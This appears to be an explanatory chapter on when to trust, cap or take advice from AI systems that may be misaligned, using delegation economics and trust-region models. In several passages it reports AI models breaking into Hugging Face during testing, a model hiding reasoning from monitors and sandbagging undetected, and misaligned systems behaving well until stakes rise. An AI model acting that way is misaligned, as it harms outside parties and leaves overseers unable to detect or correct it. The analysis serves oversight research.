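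How much routine work a user must watch before trusting that a system is aligned depends on how often a misaligned system would visibly misbehave. Suppose she starts out 80 percent confident that the system is aligned and needs odds of 100 to 1, the threshold when the worst possible loss is 100 times the possible gain. If a misaligned system would do something visibly wrong on one routine task in five, 15 independent tasks without a fault are enough. If it would do so on one task in fifty, she needs 160. If a misaligned system would behave perfectly whenever the stakes are low, no number of routine tasks will help. A long record is still good evidence of the system's competence and of any bias that appears regardless of the stakes.

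A trial record is useful against a strategic system only if the system had something to gain by misbehaving during the trial. This usually requires larger stakes, which expose the user to part of the loss she is trying to avoid. Alternatively, she could make small and large decisions look alike to the system, so that it cannot deceive her only on the large ones.

An AI system can produce this pattern without planning ahead. Developers may be able to check its answers to small questions but not to large ones. Training could then remove the false answers that are easy to detect and leave the others, which would still give the system a good record.

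### How well-meaning advisers protect their reputations

Low-stakes advice can be misleading even when the adviser has good motives. Sobel assumed that a good adviser tells the truth, and Morris examined whether one would choose to. In his model, the importance of each decision is drawn at random. A bad adviser always wants the decision-maker to take a higher action, so recommending a high action damages an adviser's reputation even if the recommendation turns out to be correct. When a decision matters little, a good adviser who wants people to listen in future may therefore recommend a low action even though the evidence favours a high one.

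If users suspect an AI assistant of favouring its provider's software, an unbiased assistant that cares about its future influence might recommend a competitor's product even when the provider's is better. Morris shows that if the current decision is important enough, there is an equilibrium in which the unbiased adviser always tells the truth, because helping now matters more to it than protecting its reputation. If the decision matters too little, the advice conveys no information in any equilibrium. Users who test an adviser only on trivial questions may therefore misjudge it, because those are the questions on which biased advisers may be most helpful and unbiased ones most guarded.

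### Raising the stakes gradually

An organisation might respond by giving a system limited authority at first and more later. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find some support for this in a model where a sender with known preferences reports what it has learned and a receiver who may be biased chooses the action. The sender is like a user who briefs an AI system and lets it decide without knowing whether it shares her aims.

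A biased system needs the user's information to achieve its own objective. If it acts on its bias, the user finds out and stops giving it truthful information. Suppose there are two decisions, each with two equally likely states, and the system's preferred action differs from the user's by as much as the two states differ from each other. With the squared losses that Atakan and colleagues use, the second decision must be at least four times as important as the first for the system not to act on its bias in the first. If the preferred actions differed by twice as much, the second decision would have to be at least sixteen times as important. Over a longer series of decisions, the stakes should start smaller and grow faster when the possible conflict is larger.

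Rising stakes give the system a reason to behave well early on, because it has more to lose later. That reason is gone by the last and largest decision. The user still has some protection because, in the equilibrium that Atakan and colleagues study, a biased system acts on its bias with some probability at each step. Many biased systems therefore reveal themselves while the stakes are small, so reaching the large decisions without doing so is some evidence that a system is unbiased. This depends on matching the stakes to the system's incentives. If the stakes grew too quickly, every biased system would have a reason to wait for a larger decision before acting on its bias.

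### Do AI advisers respond to the stakes?

Theories of reputation assume that an adviser weighs present gains against future ones. Arghal and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a language model does this. Their experiment with confidence reports varied the weight on the agent's current fee relative to its later one. In theory, a strategic agent should always claim high confidence once the weight on the current fee is large enough.

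Given the role of a strategic agent, gpt-oss-120b responded to what it stood to gain immediately but judged the later consequences poorly. Where its reputation was fragile, it exaggerated more once the current fee mattered enough, as the theory predicts. But it did the same where its reputation was secure and being caught would have done it little harm. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model underestimated how secure its reputation was.

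The experiment concerns the ratio between two fees. Multiplying both by a thousand would leave that ratio unchanged, so the theory predicts that the reports would stay the same. The result does not show whether a model becomes more or less honest when a user says that lives or millions of dollars depend on the answer.

A user could test whether the stakes affect an adviser's average error by reusing the cases with which she already measures it. She would ask each question several times, changing only the stakes she describes, and compare the reports with the known answers. She should vary what the system or its provider stands to gain separately from what she stands to lose, since the system's aversion to lying might depend on either. If the average error grows with the stated stakes, a correction measured on minor questions will be too small for major ones. If it doesn't, she has learned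 only that the description makes no difference, because a system that can tell a test from a real decision may still behave differently when the stakes are real.

| Meaning of higher stakes | Direction | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every payoff is multiplied by the same number | No change | Nothing else in the comparison is fixed |
| More uncertainty about what the adviser knows | Towards delegation | The adviser is strategic, its bias stays fixed, and β is below 0.29 times the range |
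| More uncertainty about what only the decision-maker knows | Towards keeping the decision | She cannot pass on her knowledge, and β² + τ² exceeds the loss from advice |
| Larger payoffs with a fixed cost of review | Towards advice | Advice gives the smaller loss, and *s* exceeds *F*/(*D* − *A*) |
| A worse worst case | Towards keeping control | α is below Λ/(*g* + Λ) |
| A larger gain to the adviser from lying | Away from advice: to delegation if the bias is small, to deciding alone if it is large | The cost of lying does not grow in step |
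| A decision much larger than those in the adviser's record | Towards keeping control | A misaligned adviser would gain by waiting; in the two-decision case, the later stakes are more than twice the earlier ones |

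## Delegating within limits

A decision-maker can also hand over only part of a decision. The city might let the adviser choose how much to spend, up to 90 million. The adviser still uses its knowledge in most cases, and the limit takes effect only near the top of the range, where the city can already guess the correct sum fairly well.

### The best set of permitted sums

The economist Bengt Holmström posed the general problem in 1977. A decision-maker who cannot reward or fine the adviser for its choices commits in advance to a set of permitted actions, and the adviser picks its favourite. She could permit any combination of sums, such as everything up to 30 million and exactly 75 million. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Holmström with proving that the best set is a single interval when all states are equally likely, losses are squared and the bias is constant, as in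 the flood example.

Gaps in the set do harm because they make the errors more variable. Suppose the adviser always wants to spend 10 million more than the correct sum, and the city forbids sums between 40 and 60 million. The gap changes what the adviser spends when the correct sum is between 30 and 50 million. It now spends 40 million in the lower half of that range and 60 million in the upper half, so it overspends by anything from 0 to 20 million. The average error is still 10 million, but the average squared error rises from 100 to 133. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2005) uses this argument to show that such gaps hurt both sides.

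The city needs no floor, because this adviser never wants to spend too little. It does need a cap, *c*. The adviser spends *c* whenever the correct sum is above *c* − β. If the city knew only that the correct sum lay between *c* − β and 100, it would spend the midpoint, so the best cap satisfies

*c* = (*c* − β + 100) ÷ 2, which gives *c* = 100 − β.

The cap takes effect when the correct sum is above 100 − 2β. Below that point the loss is β², as under full delegation. Above it, the error is anything up to β million in either direction, so the average loss is β²/3. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

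(1 − 2β/100) × β² + (2β/100) × β²/3 = β² − (4/3)β³/100.

| Bias β (millions) | Best cap (millions) | Loss with the cap | Loss from full delegation | Loss from equilibrium advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 23 | 25 | 159 |
| 10 | 90 | 87 | 100 | 308 |
| 20 | 80 | 293 | 400 | 608 |
| 30 | 70 | 540 | 900 | 833 |
| 40 | 60 | 747 | 1,600 | 833 |
| 50 | 50 | 833 | 2,500 | 833 |

The cap helps little when the bias is 10, because the adviser reaches it only 20 percent of the time. When the bias is 30, the adviser reaches it 60 percent of the time, and the cap helps enough to make delegation worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. Capped delegation beats deciding alone until the bias reaches 50, compared with about 28.9 without a cap. At 50, the adviser always spends the full 50 million allowed, which is what the city would have spent if it had decided alone.

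The cap also does better than the more elaborate arrangements described earlier. With a bias of 20, the cap gives a loss of 293, compared with 392 from keeping only two possible sums. With a bias of 25, it gives 417, compared with 533 from a well-chosen intermediary. Holmström's approach explains why. Whatever messages and approvals an arrangement involves, a strategic adviser in effect picks from the outcomes it can bring about, so the city can do at least as well by offering the best menu directly. This reasoning doesn't apply to an adviser that reports the correct sum plus a constant, because the city can subtract the constant and lose nothing.

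### When a simple cap is not the best limit

*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out the best set of permitted actions for a much wider range of biases, and shows that an interval is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Whether an interval is best also depends on the distribution of states. Under the condition that Ball and Gao use, an interval remains best for a bias of 10 as long as a sum must grow by at least 7 million for its likelihood to halve.

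An adviser that hedges needs a different kind of limit. Suppose it favours a sum only a fifth of the way from 50 million to the correct one, so that it favours 58 million when the correct sum is 90 million. If it has full authority, the average loss is 533. If the city permits only 25 million and 75 million, the adviser picks 75 million whenever the correct sum is above 50 million, and the loss falls to 208. This illustrates a 1991 result by Melumad and Shibano, summarised by Ball and Gao, that an interval is best unless the bias changes sharply with the state (here, the correct sum), in which case two permitted actions are better. In the flood example, two permitted sums become better than an interval when the adviser moves less than half as far from the middle as it should.

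No cap helps if the adviser wants the same thing whatever the circumstances. An adviser that gains from every extra million will always spend up to the cap, so the best cap is 50 million and the city learns nothing from the adviser. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) gives the example of financial advisers who recommend products with higher commissions whether or not they suit the client.

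Not knowing the size of the bias is less of a problem. The best single cap is then 100 minus the square root of the average of β². If the bias is equally likely to be 10 or 30, that cap is about 78 million, and the average loss is 332. The average loss would be 313 if the city knew the bias each time and set the cap to match, and 500 if it set no cap. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that one cap for everybody is best when the decision-maker dislikes large errors strongly enough, so the city would not do better by offering a menu of limits and seeing which one the adviser picked.

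Gaps can be useful after all if the adviser has to investigate before it knows anything. Ball and Gao study an adviser that chooses how much effort to put into learning the state. They find that for small biases, the best set of permitted actions has a cap and a gap around the action the adviser would take if it learned nothing. An uninformed adviser with a bias of 10 would spend 60 million. If the city forbids everything between 50 and 70 million, the uninformed adviser can do no better than 50 million. Its own average loss rises from 833 to 933, which gives it a reason to investigate, while the city's falls from 933 to 833. Ball and Gao show that the decision-maker can therefore prefer a slightly biased adviser to an unbiased one. If the adviser does learn the correct sum, the gap raises the city's average loss by only about 7. As with other arguments about effort, it is unclear whether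 such a penalty would make an AI system more diligent.

### A cap compared with a veto

Many organisations let a subordinate propose a decision that a superior can veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, even though it seems to offer the benefits of delegation with a safeguard.

Suppose the adviser has a bias of 10 million and the city spends a default of 50 million if it refuses a proposal. If the correct sum is 55 million, the adviser would like 65 million. A city that worked this out would refuse, because 50 is closer to 55 than 65 is. If the correct sum is 65 million, the adviser would like 75 million, and the city would gain by agreeing. But if the city approved 75 million, the adviser would also propose it when the correct sum was 55 million, so the city cannot infer from the proposal that the correct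 sum is 65 million.

In one equilibrium, the smallest increase the city approves is to 90 million. The adviser proposes 90 million whenever the correct sum is between 60 and 80 million, and the city spends the default when the correct sum is between 40 and 60 million. The average loss is 153, compared with 100 under full delegation. Other equilibria have smaller losses, but in all of them the city can refuse a proposal and so considers what it reveals. The adviser chooses its proposals with that in mind, much as it does when it gives advice.

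As Mylovanov restates Dessein's result, full delegation is better than the veto when the bias is at most a third of the distance from the default to the top of the range. With a default of 50 million, that is about 16.7 million. Above this, the veto is better if the decision-maker is not too averse to risk. With a bias of 30 million, there is an equilibrium in which the city never spends more than 50 million, and its loss is 687, compared with 900 under full delegation. The best cap lowers the loss further, to 540.

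Mylovanov also shows that a veto can match the best cap if the city can choose the default. With a bias of 10, the default should be 90 million. The city can infer from a proposal of 60 million that the correct sum is 50, but it approves because refusing would mean spending 90. It refuses anything above 90 million and spends 90 instead. The default works because the city likes it less than moderate proposals. When a user refuses a coding agent's change, however, the default is usually the existing program, which nobody chose for its effect on the agent's proposals.

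Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Dessein in a model where proposals differ in quality. In this model, a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it leads the subordinate to drop poor proposals that he would otherwise have carried out. The model may fit someone reviewing software changes, where a proposal can be bad in itself, better than it fits a city choosing a sum.

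An organisation can also combine the two. Mylovanov describes a US appropriation of $340 million for a visitor-tracking system. The agency could not spend $160 million of it until congressional committees had approved a plan. A user could similarly let a coding agent act freely in one folder and require approval for anything outside it.

### Limits on a system that may be misaligned

A cap protects against an adviser biased toward spending too much, but a misaligned system might spend nothing when the need is greatest. If the city doesn't know whether the system would spend too much or too little, it needs a floor as well. The table assumes that an aligned system has no bias and that a misaligned one spends whichever permitted sum is furthest from the correct one. The city's loss from deciding alone is still 833.

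| Permitted sums (millions) | Loss if aligned | Loss if misaligned | Probability of alignment needed to justify delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0 | 5,833 | 0.86 |
| 30–70 | 180 | 2,233 | 0.68 |
| 40–60 | 427 | 1,433 | 0.60 |

Narrower limits reduce the possible harm more than they reduce what an aligned system could achieve. The city can therefore delegate something even to a system it considers only slightly more likely than not to be aligned.

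*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a case where the designer of a system can also limit the information it has. The designer knows what share of each group in a population, such as an age band, a treatment would help. The payoff is 1 for treating someone the treatment helps, −1 for treating someone it harms, and 0 for leaving someone untreated. An AI system could use further data, such as medical images or clinical notes, to tell patients in the same group apart. An aligned system uses the data to maximise the designer's payoff, and a misaligned one uses it to minimise that payoff. The designer has no estimate of how likely each is. She considers the payoff in the best and worst cases, giving the worst case a weight η between 0 and 1 that reflects how cautious she is.

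She can limit the system by fixing how many patients in each group receive the treatment, so that it decides only which ones. She can also restrict the data so that every patient's estimated chance of benefiting stays between two bounds.

Suppose the treatment would help 400 of a group of 900 patients, and a designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. (Fudenberg and Liang give the same example in fractions.) Without the AI system, she would treat nobody, because the treatment harms more than half the group.

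| Arrangement | Best case | Worst case | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat 400, with unrestricted data | 400 | −400 | −100 |
| Treat 150, with data that cannot put anyone's chance below 1/3 | 150 | −50 | 25 |

With unrestricted data, an aligned system finds the 400 patients who would benefit, and a misaligned one finds 400 who would be harmed. Fixing the number treated limits the harm slightly, since a misaligned system could otherwise treat all 500 patients whom the treatment would harm. But treating fewer people reduces the possible gain and the possible harm in the same proportion. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unrestricted data, a designer who varies only the number treated always accepts one unit of worst-case loss for each unit of best-case gain.

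Restricting the data changes the ratio of possible harm to possible gain. In the last row, the data can at best identify 150 patients who are certain to benefit, leaving 750 with a one-in-three chance. An aligned system treats the 150. A misaligned system treats 150 of the others, of whom about 50 benefit and 100 are harmed, for a net harm of about 50. The designer therefore risks one unit for every three she might gain. Fudenberg and Liang show that these limits are the best possible for this group at this level of caution.

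The limits on the data are one-sided, and the side depends on whether the treatment is likely to help. If it is unlikely to help, the designer would treat nobody without the system, so the system is useful only for finding exceptions who should be treated. She therefore doesn't limit how clearly the data identify people who would benefit. Data that clearly identified people who would be harmed would add little for an aligned system, but would help a misaligned one choose whom to treat. If the treatment is likely to help, she would otherwise treat everybody, so the system's task is to find people to leave out. The data may then identify likely harm as clearly as possible, but she may limit how clearly they identify likely benefit, because a misaligned system would withhold treatment from the patients likely to benefit.

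The designer relies on the system first in groups where the treatment's success rate is close to 50 percent, the point at which treating and not treating are equally good. The guaranteed chance that a treated patient benefits cannot exceed the average for the group. In a group where the treatment helps four people in nine, she can choose data that guarantee a benefit to nearly four in nine of those treated, however badly the system chooses. Where it helps only one in ten, she can guarantee at most one in ten.

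| Age group | Share the treatment helps | Designer relies on the system if η is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

The groups come from Fudenberg and Liang's example, and the thresholds follow from their model. If harm counted three times as much as benefit, treatment would be worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeded 75 percent, and the order would instead depend on a scaled distance from that point.

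This reverses the division in the fact-checking experiment, where the AI system decided the cases it was confident about. Here the designer cannot rely on anything the system reports, and she hands over the groups where a wrong choice would do the least harm compared with her own choice.

The main practical difficulty is knowing how much the data reveal. Fudenberg and Liang let the designer choose the bounds freely and do not say how to derive them from real variables. A capable system might infer much more from a scan than the designer expected. Their model also covers only complete alignment and complete misalignment. It has only one round of decisions, so the designer cannot learn from the results.

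### Whether AI systems stay within their limits

The calculations for caps and for restricted data assume that the system cannot exceed its limits. Limits that occasionally fail can still be useful. Suppose a misaligned system restricted to between 30 and 70 million escapes the restriction one time in ten and can then spend from 0 to 100 million. The average loss rises from 2,233 to 2,593, and the probability of alignment needed to justify delegating rises from 0.68 to 0.73. These figures assume that the worst the system can do outside its limits is to misspend the same budget.

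Such a calculation leaves out the kind of harm OpenAI's models did in 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, and OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later. The company then paused new model training for two weeks, added monitoring and made its test environments more isolated. Because the victim was an outside company, the task set no limit on the loss. The week's delay in discovering the breach also matters for Fudenberg and Liang's proposal, which relies on limits that are easy to audit. An organisation can count how many patients received a treatment, but it may have no comparable count of an agent's actions outside its assigned task.

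Later models may stay within their limits better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. However, the comparison comes from the developer and doesn't include the rate for either model. Even the lower rate could be too high for a system with access to valuable accounts.

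The same document reports that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some adversarial tests, it deliberately underperformed without being detected. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates security restrictions less often overall. But to the extent that monitors depend on the written reasoning, a fall in the number of flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour, because the monitors may also be missing more violations.

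A better result for one model also does not guarantee that the next will keep to its limits equally well. A limit is more dependable if it does not require the system's cooperation. Kolotilin and colleagues mention companies that configure their software to make certain trades at certain prices unavailable. The city could likewise tell its bank to reject payments above 90 million. The cap would then hold whatever the adviser decided, provided the adviser could not change the bank's instructions. Restrictions on data are harder to enforce this way. A hospital can withhold a scan from a system that only reads the files it receives, but an agent that can search a network may find the same information elsewhere.

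## Taking advice from a system that may be misaligned

A city that only takes advice makes every payment itself, so it doesn't have to worry that the adviser will exceed its limits. It still has to decide how much to trust the advice. A user of an AI system rarely knows the system's bias exactly and may not even know its direction.

### When the direction of the bias is unknown

*Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to an expert whose bias the decision-maker does not know. It found that the decision-maker may then do better by keeping the decision and asking for advice, whereas Dessein had found that delegation is better when the conflict of interest is small enough. *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (Dominguez Martinez and Sloof, 2016) explains that Dessein assumed everyone knows the bias. Uncertainty about the bias makes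 communication more effective, so either delegating or asking for advice can be better.

A version of the flood example shows how this can happen. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to want to spend 30 million too much or 30 million too little, and only the adviser knows which. Delegating without limits gives a loss of 900 in both cases, which is worse than the loss of 833 from deciding alone. If the city knew that the bias was 30 million upward, it could not believe any advice either.

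But suppose the adviser names the sum it favours, and that sum is 60 million. The correct sum is then equally likely to be 30 million or 90 million. The average of the two is 60 million, so the city does best to spend what the adviser named. The adviser gets the sum it favours, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The same reasoning holds for any figure between 30 and 70 million. A figure above 70 million can come only from an adviser that wants the city to spend too much, and the city responds to all such figures by spending 70 million. The city's average loss is 540.

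An adviser with a known bias exaggerates to offset the city's correction. If the adviser is equally likely to want too much or too little, the city has no reason to correct the figure, so the adviser has no correction to offset. But if the adviser were 80 percent likely to want too much, a figure of 60 million would imply a correct sum of 42 million on average. The city would start subtracting and the adviser would start exaggerating, as before.

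The city would also have a loss of 540 if it delegated with a floor of 30 million and a cap of 70 million. So in this example, advice is better than full delegation but no better than delegation within well-chosen limits. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof describe a similar case from a 2012 experiment by Lai and Lim. The worker's favourite among four actions is the manager's worst, but both rank the other three the same way. If the manager keeps the decision, she can learn everything she needs and never choose the bad action. She could do equally well by delegating with that action forbidden. A shopping assistant that always ranks its provider's product first but ranks all the others fairly would be an adviser of this kind.

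### When the adviser may report anything

In these examples the city knows what each possible adviser wants. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, drop that assumption. With probability α, the adviser truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it may send any message at all. The decision-maker chooses a rule for responding to reports that maximises

α × (her average payoff if the reports are truthful) + (1 − α) × (her average payoff if the reports do her the most harm).

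Dworczak and Smolin plan for the worst case because the person taking advice cannot rule out any output from a misaligned system. She does not have to think the system is hostile.

They prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to using a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that she takes at face value. If a report falls inside the region, she treats it as true and combines it with her own information in the usual way. If it falls outside, she acts as if the adviser had reported the nearest belief on the region's edge. "Nearest" refers to consequences: the distance from a report to a belief in the region is what she would lose by acting on that belief if the report were true. (Mathematicians call this a Bregman distance.)

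In the flood example, suppose the adviser knows the correct sum and is truthful with probability 0.75. The city's trust region then runs from 36 to 64 million. The city spends 50 million if the adviser reports 50 million, but only 64 million if it reports 90 million.

If the city spent whatever the adviser reported, a misaligned adviser could do as much harm as one with full authority. The trust region limits how far any report can move spending, but it also makes the city spend too little when a truthful adviser reports a very large need.

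The edge is at 64 million because the correct sum averages 64 million when the adviser reports more than that. About 68 percent of such reports come from a truthful adviser, and in those cases the correct sum averages 82 million. The rest come from a misaligned adviser trying to cause overspending when the correct sum is below 50 million, and in those cases it averages 25 million. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average is 64 million. The city can believe reports between 36 and 64 million because they come only from a truthful adviser, since a misaligned one can do more harm with an extreme figure.

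Under this rule the city's average loss is at most 666, compared with 833 if it decides alone and as much as 1,458 if it spends whatever the adviser reports. The city would get the same guarantee by letting the adviser choose any sum between 36 and 64 million, since the city knows nothing that the adviser does not. However, delegation works only if the city commits to those limits. Dworczak and Smolin show that, under some technical conditions, a decision-maker who takes advice needs no such commitment. After each report, following the rule is already her best choice, given how the most harmful adviser would behave.

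### A doctor with an AI system's reading of an X-ray

Advice has an advantage over limited delegation when the decision-maker has information of her own. In Dworczak and Smolin's main example, a doctor decides whether a patient needs further tests. She has interviewed the patient, and an AI system has analysed an X-ray. Half of all patients are sick. The chance of illness based on the doctor's evidence alone is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and the same is true for the system's evidence. Their errors are independent. The doctor gains 1 if she tests a sick patient or sends a healthy one home, and nothing otherwise.

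For α above one half, the lower edge of her trust region is

[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] ÷ 2α,

and the upper edge is 1 minus this number. The flood example has the same formula, because in both cases the loss from acting on a wrong report grows with the square of its distance from the truth.

The table shows how often the doctor makes the right decision if a misaligned system does as much harm as it can. (Dworczak and Smolin's printed formula for her average payoff contains an error, so these figures come directly from the payoffs just described.) She is right 75 percent of the time on her own, and would be right 83.3 percent of the time with a system she knows to be truthful.

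| Probability α that the system is truthful | Reports she takes at face value | Guaranteed accuracy with the trust region | Guaranteed accuracy if she believes every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| 0.60 | 45–55% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.75 | 36–64% | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| 0.90 | 24–76% | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 0.95 | 17–83% | 81.2% | 80.4% |

A doctor who believed every report would need α to be above about 0.86 to be guaranteed any improvement over working alone. With a trust region, any α above 0.5 guarantees some improvement, though it is small when α is close to 0.5. The region grows slowly as α rises, and even when α is 0.99 it extends only to 92 percent.

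Suppose α is 0.75, the doctor's own evidence puts the chance of illness at 30 percent, and the AI system reports 95 percent. If she believed the report, the combined chance would be 89 percent, and she would order the tests. Under the trust region, she treats the report as 64 percent, which brings the combined chance to 43 percent, so she doesn't order them. If her own evidence had put the chance at 40 percent, the same report would have led her to order the tests. Even an extreme report can therefore change her decision only when her own evidence gives it some support.

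The region also depends on where the decision is most sensitive to new information. If finding a sick patient is worth more than clearing a healthy one, the doctor already leans towards testing, so high reports change her decisions less. Dworczak and Smolin show that she should then trust high reports somewhat more and low ones somewhat less. The shift is tiny in this example. When α is 0.75, making the right decision about a sick patient ten times as valuable moves each edge of the region by less than half a percentage point.

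In this model, the doctor should never tell the AI system what she learned from the interview. She can combine that evidence with the system's report herself, so sharing it wouldn't make a truthful report more useful, and a misaligned system could use it to choose the most damaging report. A user who delegates the decision, however, needs to share what she knows.

Dworczak and Smolin suggest that organisations set such a rule in advance instead of judging each case separately. The rule could replace extreme outputs with the nearest acceptable one, or send them for a second reading or further tests. The policy that worked best in the fact-checking experiment instead accepted confident predictions without replacing or checking them, but it relied on honest confidence scores, which a user who needs a trust region cannot assume.

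### How likely alignment has to be

With two possible states, such as sick and healthy, advice is guaranteed to have value only if α, the probability that the adviser is aligned, is above one half. If an adviser knows the state but is as likely to report the opposite as the truth, its reports carry no information. Advice can therefore be worthless whenever the adviser is at least as likely to be misaligned as aligned.

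When there are more possible states, a misaligned adviser has more ways to lie, but it is harder for it to make the advice worthless. Suppose exactly one of ten suppliers is sound, each is equally likely to be the sound one, and the adviser knows which it is. A company that picks at random will be right 10 percent of the time. If α, the probability that the adviser is aligned, is 0.2, a company that follows the advice will be right at least 20 percent of the time, even if a misaligned adviser always names an unsound supplier. The advice becomes worthless only when α falls to 0.1. A misaligned adviser can then name each of the nine unsound suppliers equally often, so that any recommendation is right 10 percent of the time, the same as a random pick.

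Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold depends on what the adviser knows but always lies between 1/n and 1/2, where n is the number of states. Above the threshold, advice has some value to any decision-maker for whom every piece of information has some value. That value may be small, and simply following the advice may still be a mistake. If one of the ten suppliers were a fraud, a misaligned adviser would name that one, and a company that followed the advice when α was 0.2 could be ruined.

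Having more possible states does not always lower the threshold in practice. The correct sum for the city to spend on flood defences could be anything between 0 and 100 million, but the threshold is still one half because the city can only spend more or less, and a misaligned adviser can always push it in the wrong direction.

The threshold is often higher when the decision-maker has only two actions and no information of her own. She should then generally either trust every report or ignore the adviser altogether. Take the flood barrier again (worth 1 if good and −2 if bad, with every probability of its being good equally likely), which the city would reject without advice. A truthful adviser that reported this probability would raise the city's average payoff from 0 to 0.167, because the city would accept the barrier only when its prospects were good. A misaligned adviser could reverse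 every decision and lower the payoff to −0.667. Trusting the adviser is therefore worthwhile only if α is above

0.667 ÷ (0.167 + 0.667) = 0.8.

This is the same calculation as for a severe worst case. If α is 0.75, the city should ignore the adviser, and if it is 0.85, the city should follow every recommendation. The city cannot respond partially, because it must either build the barrier or not. The doctor also has only two actions, but her own evidence varies from patient to patient, so a report she partly trusts can change her decision about only some of them.

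### Trusting a system with every decision

In Dworczak and Smolin's paper, the decision-maker always makes the final decision herself. Herrmann and colleagues consider when she should delegate the decision to an AI system if she is uncertain about its beliefs, its values and the options available to it.

Herrmann and colleagues begin with an agent that shares the principal's values and differs from her only in its beliefs. She would be willing to delegate every possible problem to this agent if and only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that, for any quantity, learning that the agent expects the quantity to be at least some amount would lead her to expect at least that amount too. They take this result from a 2021 paper by Dorst and others.

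Their example has two states, *a* and *b*, which the principal considers equally likely. In state *a*, the agent is 80 percent confident that the state is *a*. In state *b*, it is 90 percent confident that the state is *b*. There are two bets to choose between. The bet on *a* pays 1 in state *a* and loses 1 in state *b*, and the bet on *b* does the reverse. The principal expects 0 from either bet. In state *a*, the agent expects 0.6 from the bet on *a* and −0.6 from the bet on *b*, so it bets on *a*. In state *b*, it expects −0.8 from the bet on *a* and 0.8 from the bet on *b*, so it bets on *b*. The agent wins in both states, so the principal expects 1 from delegating. She totally trusts this agent because its beliefs are closer to the truth than hers in both states.

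Now suppose the agent also gets a private benefit of 0.5 from any bet on *a*. Its choice between the two bets does not change, because in state *b* it still expects only −0.3 from betting on *a*, compared with 0.8 from betting on *b*. The principal therefore loses nothing by delegating this problem to a misaligned agent. She can lose if the choice is instead whether to accept or decline a smaller bet on *a* that pays 0.1 in state *a* and loses 0.3 in state *b*. She would decline this bet, but the agent would accept it in both states because its private benefit exceeds the possible loss, and she would lose 0.1 on average.

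A principal who would delegate any problem needs nearly perfect alignment, intuitively because some problem will have stakes smaller than the private benefit, however small that benefit is. A principal who delegates only bets of size 1 can tolerate a private benefit of up to 1.6. Most organisations delegate particular kinds of task, so they need to know whether the system's bias is small compared with the stakes of those tasks.

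A principal can sensibly delegate one kind of problem to an agent even if she would disagree with some of its choices. Suppose she gives rain a 50 percent chance, while the agent will say either 60 or 40 percent. She believes that the agent is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if the agent says 60 and stay dry if it says 40. Someone will offer a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. If the price is 0.9 and the agent says 60 percent, the agent will refuse a ticket that she thinks is certain to win, but she would also have refused it on her own. She expects the agent to do at least as well as she would at any price, so she should delegate.

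Uncertainty about the agent's values can tip the balance the other way. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The principal would open it and gain 2 on average. The agent first learns one value that the box does not contain. If it shared her values, it would raise her average gain to 2.33. But this agent values opening the box either 4 too much or 3 too little, and she does not know which. If it values opening too much, it always opens the box and its extra knowledge makes no difference. If it values opening too little, it opens the box only when it has ruled out the −5, and she gains 1.83. The average is 1.92, so she should decide for herself. (A total in the published example makes the gap look larger, but the conclusion is the same.)

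An agent's reach, meaning the range of options open to it, can matter more than its beliefs or values. Herrmann and colleagues compare a principal who can open three kinds of box with an agent who can open the same three and two better ones. If each kind is equally likely to come up, she gains 0.67 on average and the agent gains 1.90, although both reason in the same way. Delegating would still be better for her if the agent kept 1.20 for itself. She could even gain by delegating to an agent that tried to harm her, if its worst option were better for her than her own best. But an agent with greater reach may also have far worse options than she does, such as access to other people's computers.

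### Where the probability of alignment comes from

Dworczak and Smolin take α as given, and a user has no obvious way to measure it. Benchmark accuracy is not an estimate of α. An honest system that is often unsure counts as truthful in their model, because its reports reflect its uncertainty. A system that answers 95 percent of test questions correctly might still send harmful reports on the decisions that matter most.

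Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could sometimes delegate, sometimes decide for herself, and learn by comparing the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning procedure moved towards the best policy. But they note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The simulated agents also behaved the same way throughout, unlike a system that stays honest on small decisions while waiting for a large one.

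A trust region does not require a precise estimate of α. Suppose the doctor thinks α is 0.90 when it is 0.75. Her guaranteed accuracy is 75.6 percent, about one point below the best possible and still slightly better than working alone. If she thinks α is 0.75 when it is 0.90, her guaranteed accuracy is 78.8 percent, compared with a best possible 79.7. A larger error can do real harm. If she thinks α is 0.90 when it is 0.60, her guaranteed accuracy falls to 71.5 percent. Underestimating α is the safer mistake, because a narrower region brings her closer to relying on her own evidence.

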